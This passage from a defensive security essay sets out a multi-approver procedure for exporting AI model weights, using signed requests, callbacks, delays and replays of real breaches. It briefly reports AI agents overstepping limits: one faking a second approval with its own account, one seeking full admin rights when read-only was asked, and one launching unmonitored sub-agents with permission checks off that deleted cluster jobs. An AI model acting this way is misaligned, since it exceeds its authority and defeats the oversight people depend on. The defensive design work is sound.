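| 10. Emergency export | Three approvers and a one-hour delay | 110 minutes extra |
| 11. Report a mistake | Any approver can stop the export alone | 1 minute, plus 60 to investigate |

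An ordinary export uses steps 2 to 8 and takes 56 minutes of people's time.

#### What needs approval

Four people spend half a day listing every action that could let weights leave the store. From that list, they select for approval any export of a full weight file and any change to the store's access code, its list of approvers or the approval rules. They include these changes because anyone who could make them alone could bypass approval. RAND likewise warns against approval rules that people can bypass through a system feature or by opening the files another way.

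Most researchers need to run the model but don't need a copy of it, so their access can be limited to an interface that returns only a small amount of output. RAND gives the example of a server limited to 400 kilobytes an hour, at which rate extracting a terabyte would take about 285 years. A limit like this offers protection even if someone forgot to include an action on the approval list, and it doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

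Cutting the list also limits the staff time the procedure takes. Four exports a month take less than four hours. Applying the same steps to 20 internal file moves a day would take almost 19 hours a day, and the approvers would soon stop reading the requests.

#### The request

Leila opens the request page on a company-managed laptop and touches her security key to submit the form. Nobody can submit it with only a stolen password or from a private computer.

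An AI agent may draft a request for the requester, but it can't submit or approve one. According to ai.rud.is, an agent in a July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute submitted a change containing hidden malicious code to a public software project, then faked an approval from a second account it controlled. A system that only counts accounts is vulnerable to this, so the store should count people, each with a key that the company handed over in person.

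On the form, Leila chooses the destination from a list of company sites, so the approvers see "Leeds data centre" instead of a network address. Adding a site to the list also needs approval. The store fills in the file's name and size. For the purpose, she picks one of a few standard reasons and adds the project ticket number, because a large free-text box would give an impostor room to invent a story. The request expires after three working days.

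The approval form must describe what the system will do, which can differ from what someone asked for. Anthropic describes a case in which one of its employees told Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and an automatic check blocked it. An approver who saw only "billing access" would have had no reason to object.

#### The queue

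Approvers open the approval queue themselves, from a bookmark on their work laptops, at 10 a.m. and 3 p.m. Because these times are fixed, an attacker can't choose a moment when approvers are busy. The system sends no approval prompts, so any message with an "approve" button is fake.

The system assigns each request to two of the ten approvers at random and brings in a substitute if one is away. Here it chooses Tom and Aisha. Random assignment keeps an attacker from seeking out the two most careless approvers, so the attacker's odds are the same as if the pool had two approvers instead of ten. The queue also hides from each approver whether the other has approved, because Aisha might read less carefully if she saw Tom's name.

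Tom and Aisha each spend ten minutes on the request. The main drawback is the delay, since a request that just misses the afternoon session waits 19 hours, or over a weekend. Push prompts would eliminate most of that delay, but they would also let whoever controls a requester's account decide when and how often to interrupt the approvers.

#### Signing the exact request

When Leila submits the form, the store assembles a record, *r*. It contains her name, the file's name and a fingerprint of its contents, the destination, size, purpose and expiry, and a random number that the store will use only once. The store then applies a hash function, *H*, which is a public calculation that turns a record of any length into a short number of fixed length, called a digest:

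*d* = *H*(*r*)

Changing one character of the record produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same digest if the hash function is good.

In an ordinary FIDO2 login, a security key signs a random challenge. Here the challenge is the digest *d*, and Tom and Aisha each touch their own key to sign it.

Just before the copy starts, the store builds a new record, *r*′, from the operation it is about to carry out, and computes *d*′ = *H*(*r*′). It uses Tom's and Aisha's public keys to check that both signatures cover *d*′. If somebody has changed the destination, the file or the expiry since Tom and Aisha signed, *d*′ no longer equals *d* and both signatures fail. The store also rejects two signatures from the same person, and it marks the request as used once it has sent the copy.

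Online payments provide a precedent. Under the European Union's rule on "dynamic linking", a bank must show the payer the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. A code for €500 to one shop can't authorise €600, or €500 to another shop.

Signing takes each approver about a minute. A security key without a display can't show what it is signing, so the approver has to trust another device's screen. *Breaching Security Keys without Root* (Mahdad, Jubur and Saxena, 2024) examines this weakness.

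At Bybit, every signer trusted the same page. Tom and Aisha therefore use different viewing programs. Separate teams maintain them, and both programs read the record directly from the store. The second program would take weeks of engineering time and is probably the most expensive part of the design. A smaller company might settle for one very simple program on a dedicated laptop. That would be harder to tamper with, but one successful attack would still deceive both approvers.

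#### The phone calls

Before Tom signs, he looks Leila up in the staff directory and rings her. He asks her to tell him the destination and purpose instead of reading them out for her to confirm. If a stranger submitted the request, she will know nothing about it. If malware on her laptop altered the form, her answer won't match the request on Tom's screen.

Aisha rings Leila's manager and asks whether the project needs a copy in Leeds. If she rang Leila instead, both approvers would be relying on the same person's account. The directors at Pathé made a similar mistake when they raised their doubts with the fraudsters.

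Each call occupies two people for five minutes. If nobody picks up, the request stays pending. The phone number called must have been on record for at least a month, as in the account reset procedure.

#### Caps, delays and notices

Leila may have one request open at a time and submit three a week. At four exports a month, the cap will rarely delay anyone. If Tom or Aisha refuses a request, she can resubmit it once. It goes back to the same two people with the reason for the refusal at the top, so she can correct an honest mistake but can't take the request to a different approver. Approvals don't carry over to the new version.

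After the second signature, the store waits 24 hours, not counting weekends, and notifies Leila, her manager and all ten approvers. Any of the ten can cancel the export. RAND recommends its 24-hour wait for code changes, not for copies of the weights, but the same reasoning applies. If an attacker has taken over two approvers' laptops without being noticed, the other eight approvers still have time to cancel the export.

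The delay adds 24 hours of waiting but only about a minute of reading for each of the other eight people. How much it helps depends on whether they read the notices. If each person has a 10% chance of spotting a false request, at least one will spot it 57% of the time, but if each has a 2% chance, that falls to 15%. Notices can become as routine as prompts, and each person may assume that someone else has looked. The company could name one of the eight each week to read every request carefully, which would take another ten minutes per export.

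#### Replacing an approver's keys

Owen's counterpart at this company can't reset an approver's account, and approvers can't reset their own online. Mandiant also advises against self-service resets for administrators. Each approver has two registered keys, so one who loses a key can normally use the other. RAND recommends making it easy and blameless to report a lost device. An approver who expects to be blamed may spend the weekend searching before telling anyone.

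If an approver loses both keys, two other approvers meet them in person, check their identity and sign a record that names the new key. This takes the three people about 20 minutes each. All ten approvers get a notice, and the new key can't approve anything for three days. The company replaces one approver's keys at a time, so an impostor can't collect two votes in one visit.

The store keeps its own list of requesters' and approvers' public keys. If it relied on the company's login system to identify them, an administrator of that system could impersonate any two approvers.

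#### Emergencies

A single approver can immediately take urgent actions that make the weights safer, such as stopping a transfer, suspending an account or disconnecting the store.

The company may need to copy weights out quickly, for example if a data centre is failing and it needs another copy by that night. The emergency path shortens the delay from 24 hours to one hour and keeps the signatures and phone calls. Because an impostor will always have a reason to hurry, it also adds a third approver, who must be an executive and who rings the manager of the receiving site. The third approver's work takes about 20 minutes, and three people spend half an hour the next day reviewing what happened.

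RAND's third level calls for an executive to approve every full copy, so this design falls short of it. The company involves an executive only in emergencies because a busy person may sign routine requests without reading them. A company that wants to meet RAND's standard can make an executive one of the two ordinary approvers, which adds no time if the executive actually reviews the requests.

The executive's signature is only one of three. Anthropic's current safety policy recommends that the industry protect against insiders up to and including the chief executive, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Attackers would have good reason to impersonate a chief executive who could order the store to skip the other approvers.

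The emergency permission expires with the request, because temporary exceptions otherwise tend to stay in place. According to ai.rud.is, in one incident at Anthropic, old instructions led an AI agent to start further agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. The agents were also outside the company's monitoring, so people found out about them only through the deletion.

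#### When an approver makes a mistake

That evening, Tom realises that he signed without ringing Leila. He presses a stop button in the queue, which takes a minute and requires no explanation. If the 24-hour delay is still running, nothing has left the store.

Once the copy has started, there is less time to react. At one gigabit per second, a terabyte takes about two hours and 13 minutes to send. RAND warns that even a quarter of a model's weights might provide dangerous capabilities, and a quarter would be sent in 33 minutes. The store therefore encrypts the file before sending it and holds back the decryption key until an hour after the transfer ends. If Tom presses the button before then, the recipient can't decrypt the file.

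The security team then rings Leila, suspends her account if she didn't make the request, and looks for other requests from the same laptop. This might take an hour. A false alarm delays Leila by another day or two, which the company should accept without complaint. It should also promise not to discipline an approver who reports an honest mistake, as Cloudflare did with the employees who had typed their passwords into a fake page.

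The company can look for mistakes as well as wait for reports of them. Once a month, it could add to the queue a false request that the store would never carry out. With four genuine exports a month, one request in five would be false, which would give approvers a reason to keep checking. Each test would take up to 40 minutes of reading and calls. The results would be a rough guide at best, because 12 tests a year are too few to measure a low error rate.

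### The three breaches replayed

#### Twitter

A caller posing as IT could still persuade Leila to visit a fake login page, but her key wouldn't sign anything there. The caller would have a better chance by asking her to submit a genuine request, perhaps using a story about an urgent backup.

Leila would then confirm the request to Tom because she believes the caller's story. Aisha's call to the manager is more likely to expose the story, unless the caller has already spoken to the manager too. Even if everyone believed it, the form would only send the file to a site on the company's list. The caller would have to control one of those sites or deceive someone again to get a new one added.

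#### Uber

An attacker couldn't send repeated prompts, as the Uber attacker did, because approvers don't receive prompts. He could still message Tom on WhatsApp, pose as a colleague and beg him to hurry. But Tom can approve only what is in the queue, and the attacker can't add anything to it with a contractor's stolen password.

The attacker's actions after logging in are more worrying. If KPMG's account is right, he found an administrator's password in a script and needed no further approvals. Someone could bypass the approval step if a similar password let them copy files straight from the store. The company should search for such passwords, and no single administrator account should be able to read a full weight file. Mandiant recommends removing permanent administrator access to cloud systems and requiring approval and a justification each time somebody activates a powerful role.

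#### MGM

If the MGM intruders used the method Okta described, they asked a helpdesk to reset a highly privileged account. The helpdesk at Leila's company can't reset an approver's account, but an attacker might still talk it into resetting the account of a login system administrator. The attacker could then use that account to impersonate much of the staff.

That administrator couldn't produce Tom's or Aisha's signature, since the store checks signatures against its own list of keys. But the administrator might be able to read the approvers' email, delete the notices and change Leila's phone number in the directory. The month-long rule for phone numbers helps if the administrator can't also change the date on the record. The approvers should see notices in the queue as well as by email.

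### The remaining risk

The design protects best against strangers who rely on a stolen password, repeated prompts or a single phone call. It is weaker against someone who can deceive both Leila and her manager. Two dishonest approvers and a dishonest requester could also get around the signatures, and the only remaining safeguards would be the delay and the attention of eight colleagues.

Malware that reached both viewing programs could repeat the deception used at Bybit. If the attackers showed everyone the genuine request, Tom's call to Leila would not expose the false destination, because her answer would match what he saw. The store's final check would not help either, because the signatures would match the altered operation. Building the record inside the store and keeping the viewing programs simple make this attack harder but don't rule it out.

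An attacker who exploits a flaw in the store's software may never make a request for anyone to approve. Limits on outgoing data are the better defence against that attack. Anthropic described its own limits as preliminary in 2025, and hopes eventually to set them low enough that stealing weights without detection becomes very difficult. The approved copy is also a risk, because its security depends on the controls in Leeds once it arrives there. Anthropic requires outside partners that host its models to have equivalent security, including approval controls for deployments.

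The store also protects only the weights file, while much of what makes a model valuable is knowledge of how to build it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some of this knowledge can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A caller who failed to get the weights from Leila might still learn something useful by asking her how the model works.
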